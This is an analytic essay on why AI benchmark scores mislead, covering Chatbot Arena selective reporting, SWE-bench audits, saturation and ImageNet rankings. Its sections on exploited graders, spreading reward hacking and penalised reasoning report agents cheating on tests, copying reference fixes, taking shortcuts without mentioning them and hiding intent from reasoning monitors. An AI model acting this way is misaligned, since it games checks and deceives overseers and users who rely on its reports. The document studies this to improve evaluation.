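The researchers also looked at ARC and HellaSwag, two tests with four possible answers to each question. Testers normally don't show the model the list of answers, but check which one it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage over older ones in this format, but they had a large advantage when the researchers presented the same questions as ordinary multiple choice. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the questions hadn't changed. Skill at choosing from a list fits much better, so practice with the format may well have mattered more than contamination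 for these models.

As with the small TinyGSM model, the newer models' gains were real but are weaker evidence of general ability than they look. Giving every model equal practice also removes any advantage a developer earned by choosing better training material. The size of the effect may differ today, since the study covers models from a period when many had seen little practice material of this kind.

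The newer model's lead matters to the tutoring company if children will type in problems that look like GSM8K. It is much weaker evidence that the newer model can explain why a third is bigger than a quarter. If the company plans to fine-tune whichever model it chooses, it should compare the candidates after giving them all the same training.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

A company can also get a higher score by taking a test many times and publishing only the best result. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. On the scale commonly used for such ratings, the probability that model A beats model B is

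P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(B − A)/400</sup>)

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points about 51.6%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions on the site and could choose which one to publish. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

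Even if all the versions were equally good, the one with the highest score would be the one that got lucky. In the paper's own trials on the site, a rating typically had a 95% interval of about 21 points on either side, or a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the higher of two identical models' ratings would be about 6 points too high on average. The highest of 10 would be about 17 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 22.

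Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals overlap and the difference is within ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the noise is what allows a developer to raise its score by choosing the higher of two ratings.

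The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the gain. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ from one another, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as people cast new votes. LMArena's figure is more believable for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

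The rest of the gain remains after new votes come in. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that is harder to attribute to luck. A company that tries 27 versions will probably find one that voters really prefer. LMArena thinks this is good, since a benchmark should help people find the best model. It is good for users who share the voters' tastes. But a reader who uses the ranking to compare companies should know that one had 27 attempts and another had one. If voters like something that doesn't serve the reader's goal, such as flattery, they will keep rewarding it in new votes.

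Private testing also brings in data, because real users send requests to every version on the site. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from nothing to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests with a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues note that rankings on ArenaHard and the Arena have a correlation of 98.6%, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data.

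Both sides had a stake in the dispute, because several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena says that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit several versions. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the rating would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, so a company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies ignored the unpublished scores, from which the public could have learned how well companies were doing at building useful models.

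Outsiders can't detect selective reporting from the published score. Singh and colleagues had to collect contests from the site for months to identify the hidden versions. If companies stated how many versions they had tested, a reader who also knew the standard error could estimate how much of the rating is luck.

### Exploited graders

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that doesn't achieve the task's purpose. It is easiest to study in agents, which can often affect the computer that marks their work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separates three questions an investigator should ask: whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the score still supports the claim people want to make.

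An agent can behave perfectly and score well without the goal being reached. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which a tool reports that it has updated a patient's record. The tool never changes any records, but the grader accepts its message as proof. The benchmark's success rate therefore measures whether agents send the right request, not whether records are correctly updated.

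In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (May 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks. They built BenchJack, an AI system that looks for flaws in a benchmark's software and then tries to exploit them to get the highest possible score. It got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, it could pass only some of the tasks this way. The most common flaws were poor separation between the agent and the grader, and graders that relied on information the agent could alter.

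BenchJack's results show that cheating is possible, but they give little evidence of how companies got their published scores, because BenchJack could read the grader's code and was told to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) set a harder test, in which three leading models looked for shortcuts without seeing the grader's code. They found shortcuts in 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Those models were also told to cheat, but some models cheat without being told to. Wang, Li and colleagues cite METR's finding that two models from 2025, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

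An evaluator can look for reward hacking by reading records of what the agent did, but this is unreliable and comes too late to fix the test. The evaluator can instead attack the benchmark before releasing it. When Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent repair the ten benchmarks, almost all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then attacked again, and the repairs had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks. After three rounds of attack and repair, those four had fewer than 10% of tasks still vulnerable, and two of them had none. The other six had flaws in their basic design that small repairs could not remove.

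A second audit from the same month, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used an AI auditor to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. That figure is not the share of tasks that agents can pass by cheating, because many of the faults make a task harder to pass, such as unclear instructions, missing software or a grader that rejects correct answers. Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, so the faults in those two benchmarks seem to have lowered scores more than they raised them.

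The auditor also makes mistakes. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of its major findings and at least partly confirmed 91%. It missed about a third of the faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had found. Despite these errors, the differences between subjects are large enough to matter. The auditor reported major faults in 13.2% of mathematics tasks, compared with 41.5% of medical tasks and 42.2% of safety tasks.

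Newer benchmarks still have some of these problems. *Veritas* (2026) found that the official graders accepted a defective result in 6 of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 graders either accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Such faults would change a score much less than BenchJack did, but they could easily account for a lead of two or three points.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

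Most of these audits study one agent at a time, although companies increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether cheating spreads. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could pass that test only by using a trick their instructions forbade, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

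When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code submissions, which showed whether the system had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid considers two explanations, and there is evidence for both. The label may act as permission to cheat. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. The record may also show agents how to cheat, which would explain why rejection offered limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

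In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In one experiment with smaller teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted into the record.

These rates don't measure how common cheating is in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem had a test that honest code could not pass. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Another study Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so the models' ranking may depend on the set-up. Still, the same model can behave very differently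 once it sees its teammates' work, and testing it alone would miss that.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so their scores may not describe how they act in ordinary use.

### Penalising the visible sign

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for signs of cheating. If a model writes that it will get round the tests instead of fixing the program, a monitor can catch it. Developers could also penalise such remarks during training. In October 2026 Google reported the results of a small training run that put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning.

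Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Anyone counting those words would have thought cheating was declining. But signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

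Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and that the total rose by the same 26% as the signs in the solutions. By the end it would be taking 126 shortcuts, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have increased about fourfold, while the ones it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop is much larger because it measures words, and a model can mention a shortcut in fewer words.

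Before the penalty, the words were a useful sign of a shortcut because the model produced them while planning one. Under the penalty, the model could improve its reward by either not taking shortcuts or not writing about them. Shortcuts could still earn a high score on the task, so the model gave up less reward by leaving out the words. Training therefore favoured attempts that took a shortcut without mentioning it, and the words became a less reliable sign of the behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this causal Goodhart, since the training changed the sign without changing the behaviour.

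This explanation is supported by a similar run where the process that gave the penalty could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The direction of the result agrees with earlier work by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid describes. When they made a monitor's verdict part of the reward, strongly trained agents kept cheating, but their reasoning hid the intention.

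Developers can keep a model's written reasoning more useful as a sign of cheating by not penalising what the model writes there, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Vaid cites a 2026 study in which models learned to conceal their cheating even though the penalty applied only to their final actions. A developer who relies on written reasoning therefore needs to keep checking it against something else, as Google did by examining the solutions.

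### Saturation

A benchmark can also become uninformative because the leading models all do well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the leading models and those scores are near the highest that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but well below that level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may still score clearly higher than the rest.

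Their index of saturation compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the standard error of that gap:

S = exp( −[ (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / SE ]<sup>2</sup> )

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high or very high.

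That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the noise. They treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, to prevent very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model gets 95% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth-best gets 92%. With the usual formula, the standard error of the gap is 1.7 points and the index is 0.05, which is low. Treating the test as if it had 20 questions raises the standard error to 7.8 points and the index to 0.86, which is high. When the researchers used the real number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order from most to least saturated hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is a better guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than to how many are.

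Keeping the questions private did not seem to prevent saturation, but the sample included only four private benchmarks. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the simple trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

Small gains near the top of a saturated test are especially hard to interpret. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues cite a finding that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. If the official answers to all of those questions were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 93.5%. A model that scored 96% would have to match some of the wrong official answers, which it could do by memorising them.

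If a valid test is saturated, with every leading model getting nearly everything right, the models may have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues therefore treat saturation as neutral. A buyer who needs only that task done can choose on price, and a researcher who wants to compare the models needs a harder test.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan and colleagues, introduced a set of very difficult academic questions in early 2025 as one attempt at a harder test. The best model at the time scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

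Some of that rise may have come about in the ways described above. The model could use tools when it earned the later score, and if those included a web search, it might have found published questions with their answers. Developers have also had almost two years to train on similar material. But the rise is 66 points, about three times what practice added on GSM8K, and the questions were hard enough that every leading model did poorly on them in 2025. The most likely main reason for the rise is that models have become much better at answering difficult academic questions. Testing Fable 5.2 without web access on equally hard questions written after its training cut-off would show how much of the gain remains.

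## Coding benchmarks from 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI agents can fix real software. In February 2026 it advised developers to stop reporting scores on the test and use SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Several groups have examined the two benchmarks and found leaked answers, shortcuts and faulty graders affecting the same scores.

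### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023 and takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. *UTBoost* (2025) counts 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of edits to the code.

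The developers who fixed the issue also wrote tests, short programs that check how the code behaves. The agent never sees them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the grader applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of these tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests should show whether the patch resolves the issue. The second group passed both before and after, so these tests should show whether the patch has broken anything else. The score is the share of issues for which the patch passes every test in both groups.

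Grading with the developers' own tests is realistic and takes little effort, but the tests were written to check one particular fix, and the grader uses them to judge fixes nobody had thought of. In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a setting called `copy` has no effect. The developers discussed it, decided to retire the setting, and added a warning that says so. The hidden test passes only if the warning matches word for word, so an agent that read the report and made the setting work would fail.

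### From 1,699 problems to 500

To remove tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the problems. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question or reported another major fault. The reviewers found 38.3% of the descriptions too vague and 61.1% of the tests potentially unfair, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the problems, which left about 540. From these it chose a final set of 500, keeping as many as it could of the problems that would take a programmer over an hour and picking the rest at random.

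GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The filter had removed many hard problems along with the unfair ones, but average results also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which shows that the original benchmark had underrated the models.

The reviewers mainly looked for tests that reject good work. They could comment that a test was too easy to pass, but they didn't rate the problems on this. The filter was therefore much better at finding reasons a score might be too low than reasons it might be too high.

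### How people used the scores

OpenAI wanted a better benchmark partly for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks from its models. It used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for the "Medium" level of risk from models acting on their own. A score that is too low is the dangerous error for that purpose because OpenAI might not notice what a model can do, whereas a score that is too high is worse for a customer choosing a coding tool.

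Customers used benchmark scores to help choose models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) says the scores regularly appear in launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings, and cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine input to choosing a model. These officers may have treated the scores as only one piece of evidence among many. Ganhotra also imagines an engineering director who treats a score as an authority, reorganising a team after seeing "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales deck. The survey doesn't establish how many real directors behave this way.

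### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

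In 49 of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, can draw diagrams of a program. A user opened an issue asking for these diagrams to include type hints, the notes programmers add to indicate, for instance, that a value should be text. The developers' fix included a new function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests load by name, but the issue never mentions that name. A patch that draws correct diagrams but gives its function a different name therefore fails before the tests check any diagrams.

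In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things the description left out. In one, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues in a single change. The description covers only one of these issues but the tests check all three, so models often failed even after making the fix they were asked for. The other seven problems had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a model often failed them. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full 500. The benchmark's true error rate could be higher, because nobody on the project audited the other 362. Since o3 passed those consistently, few of them can have tests that reject most valid patches, but they could still have tests that accept bad ones.

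Even 16% is well above an earlier estimate. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. They checked by hand 40 of the 85 problems that none of the top five systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to the rest of the unsolved problems gives about 6% of the benchmark. Extending it to problems that only one or two of the five systems had solved gives about 10%.

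Brand and Denain considered themselves strict and their figure an upper bound. OpenAI searched a larger pool of problems and found faults in 59% of them, compared with Brand and Denain's 35%. Its reviewers had more time for each problem, but some of the difference probably reflects different judgements about what a good programmer should be able to guess from a bug report. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

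### Answers from memory

If all 82 faulty problems were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score was already within three points of that. Some models also seemed to have inside knowledge. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was perhaps added around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework involved, and it included the parameter because hidden tests might check for it.

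Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score rose over the previous six months. Some of the answers may have been lucky guesses, so memorization may not account for all 6.2 points, but only a few such tasks are enough to change which model is in the lead.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the benchmark, adjusting its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each reproduced the human-written fix, or exact details of the task, for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the task's ID. A second model checked that GPT-5's questions didn't give too much away. This is convincing evidence of contamination in all three models, but OpenAI didn't publish how many problems were affected, so nobody can work out from it how many points memorization added to the models'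 scores.

### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be a harder benchmark with clearer tasks. It has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, and many of them require changes to several files. People wrote out the requirements for each task instead of relying on the original bug report. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the best models solved about 23% of the tasks, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. According to a later description of the benchmark, a professional engineer reviewed every problem and removed ambiguous tests. When OpenAI checked whether models had memorized the tasks, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Recommending SWE-Bench Pro was reasonable at the time.

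The best score then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and a researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers in a parallel review, five to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. In one broken task, the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and didn't name a replacement.

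These figures can all be correct only if models passed broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means a model passed 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If 200 were broken, the lower count, it must have passed at least 56. In general, if a share *b* of the tasks is broken, any score above 1 − *b* must include broken tasks. With *b* at about 30%, that means every score above 70%.

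A model can pass a broken task by writing an incomplete fix that the tests don't catch. The engineers named such tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, or about 69. By their count, then, at least 36 of the 105 passes were on tasks with some other main fault, such as an unstated requirement. A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, which would be good programming, but it can also remember the original fix or look it up.

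The solutions were easy to look up. According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve found that the tasks came with the project's full history, including the human solution. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in June for this reason. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two thirds. The original score did not distinguish these from the tasks it failed without GitHub.

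The developers knew about some of these problems. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still published SWE-Bench Pro scores in launch announcements that spring, with footnotes about memorisation. Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI never released its verdicts on individual tasks. Without them, outsiders can't recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

### The repaired benchmark

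In October 2026, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, using 23 engineers and 404 hours of review. They also sorted the faults by type and found that most had been making scores too low.

| Main fault | Likely effect on scores | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the task doesn't mention | Too low | 119 | 22 |
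| Task contradicts the tests | Too low | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or set-up decides the result | Too low | 228 | 19 |
| Task gives away part of the solution or tests | Too high | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Too high | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |

To check each repair of a confirmed fault in the instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new text. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The new version of the benchmark also blocks the agent's internet access and grades its patch on a fresh copy of the project.

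With these safeguards, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, failing four. In one of the repaired tasks, the instructions now say to remove the ending ".app" from a program's name. No system had solved this task before the repair, but all five that Dan and colleagues compared solved it afterwards. Evidently, faults in the benchmark caused many of the models' last failures on the old version. The solutions to the tasks are public and older than the models, so the models may still have benefited from remembering them, but the result is strong evidence that the best systems can make almost any change of this kind when someone describes it properly.

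It is weaker evidence that all the patches were right. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model try to write wrong patches that would pass, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. An agent trying to solve the task will produce such patches much less often. The same approach worked on 9 of 112 tasks in another benchmark, DeepSWE, but AI reviewers judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from its public leaderboard to be wrong.

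Other estimates are far higher. Rajan describes TestJack, an audit that wrote extra tests for requirements a patch might have missed and kept only the tests that the human-written fix passed. It rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing results on five benchmarks. The share of undeserved passes seems to depend heavily on the benchmark and on how thorough the audit is.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

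Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, may not want a patch even if it works. They also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and comes with tests.

In METR's small 2025 study, *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed. None was ready to merge into the project. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. The reviewers estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes of work on average, while the tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours. So the agent's work still had considerable value, which the count of mergeable patches doesn't reflect.

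In March 2026 METR published a larger study with four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues, under the same blind conditions as the 47 human patches mentioned earlier. The 68% acceptance rate for those human patches served as the baseline.

To adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR divided their acceptance rate by this baseline of 68%. For example, if a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of issues and maintainers accept them on 25%, the adjusted acceptance rate is about 37%, and the gap shrinks from 35 points to 23. On average, maintainers' acceptance was 34.9 points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards (standard error 2.7). Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have been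 merged, even after the adjustment.

That published standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, so it understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The gap in the example is real, but its adjusted size would then be anywhere from 14 to 29 points.

Some of the maintainers' objections were about style. Others were that the patch broke other code or didn't fix the issue, which are failures by any standard, and the tests had missed them. METR also estimated the length of task, in terms of how long it would take a person, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes as measured by the tests, but about 8 minutes as measured by the maintainers' judgments.

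The study has several limits, most of which METR states. Each model got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, but METR's instruction to overlook missing tests favoured the models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The gap showed some sign of growing over time, but this trend largely disappeared when METR looked only at the leading model of each period. METR's advice to treat a benchmark as one piece of evidence follows from the size of the gap, not the trend.

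### Tests with 2026 models

Later studies have used newer models, though the main ones don't repeat METR's design. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite METR's findings as a reason for building a benchmark around what maintainers would accept. The researchers work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and decided which faults would stop them from merging a patch. A patch scores zero if it has any of these faults and loses points for lesser ones. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

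The standard can be very demanding. In one task, the agent has to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but Lu and colleagues count this as a fault that blocks merging, because the two parts of the warning would end up in different places if someone later changed where warnings go. That may well matter to a maintainer, but probably not to a customer who needs a working program soon.

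Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the harder version described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), and Artificial Analysis got a similar result when it tested the model. The score somewhat understates how many patches would be acceptable, because a patch with no blocking fault can still lose points for style.

Replit, another company that sells a coding agent, tests whether agents can build entire products. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes 17 web applications that agents build up over 241 requests. A finished application counts as a success only if it passes all its test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product at most 65% of the time.

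This can happen even if the grader works correctly. There are 544 plans, an average of 32 per product. If each plan had an independent 98% chance of passing, all 32 would pass only about 52% of the time (0.98<sup>32</sup>). A model can therefore be very good at passing individual plans and still often fail the whole product. This may soon change, because the success rate on the public products rose from 3% to 53% across three releases of one model family.

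The largest gap comes from a simulated software company, where each assignment involves 26 artificial colleagues with scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for the required changes but fully completed under 8% of the assignments. Much of the difficulty is in finding out what the colleagues want, which SWE-bench was not designed to measure.

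### Two errors in opposite directions

OpenAI found that the tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected good patches, while METR found that they accepted inadequate ones. METR also looked for wrongly rejected patches and found them on only 1 of 27 issues. These results are compatible because OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up, while METR's 27 issues were a small, non-random sample. OpenAI also judged patches by whether the code worked, and METR by whether a maintainer would merge them, so rejecting a working but badly written patch could be wrong by OpenAI's standard and correct by METR's.

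If *q* is the share of a model's patches that are good enough, *r* the share of good patches that the grader rejects, and *a* the share of inadequate patches that it accepts, the score is

*s* = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 patches are good, and that the grader rejects a fifth of the good ones and accepts 30% of the others. Then 48 good patches and 12 inadequate ones pass, so the score is 60%, which matches the true share of good patches. If somebody fixes only the tests that unfairly reject good patches, the score rises to 72%, so the benchmark is fairer but overestimates how many patches are good.

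Subtracting a fixed number of points doesn't help either, because the errors differ between models. If a second model produces just as many good patches but has memorized enough of the reference fixes to get 60% of its inadequate patches accepted, it also scores 72%. The errors differed in METR's study too. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the maintainers objected much more to the quality of GPT-5's code. Based on their decisions, GPT-5 could handle tasks of about 2 minutes, and Claude could handle tasks of about 8 minutes.

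## Why rankings can hold when scores do not

The tests in SWE-bench Verified inflated some models' scores more than others', so they could mislead people about which model was better as well as how good each one was. But if a benchmark's scores are off by about the same amount for every system, its ranking is still right, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. Benchmarks have often ranked systems correctly despite such errors, which is the best scientific argument for them.

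People use scores to judge which system is better, how good a system is, and whether it has the ability the benchmark is named after. These judgements need different evidence. Using the earlier equation M = G + D, system A outscores system B when

G<sub>A</sub> + D<sub>A</sub> > G<sub>B</sub> + D<sub>B</sub>

Suppose systems A and B deserve scores of 60% and 50%, but a test overrates them by 25 and 22 points. They score 85% and 72%, so the ranking is correct, but a customer would be wrong to expect A to succeed 85% of the time. If the test overrated B by 37 points, B would score 87% and rank first. A ranking is therefore reliable only if the errors are similar, while judging how good a system is requires errors that are small or known. Showing that a system has the ability the test is meant to measure requires evidence of construct validity, which neither a stable ranking nor an accurate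 score provides.

### New photographs for an old test

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used to test whether a program can name what is in each one. Throughout the 2010s, researchers compared their programs on the same test images, which anyone could download, so it was reasonable to suspect that the programs had become good at those particular images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website as the original, uploaded at around the same time, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, yet the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and was 64th both times. A simple line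 described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old images would get about 68.6% on the new ones, and a model that scored 70% would get about 57.5%. Both scores fall by more than 11 points, but the gap between them grows slightly, from 10 points to about 11. If the newer models had got ahead by adapting to the old images, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones.

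The researchers found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, where each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one. Many of the old scores were close to 100%, so any harder test would have spread them out. The stable order is therefore better evidence than the 1.69 figure that the models had really improved.

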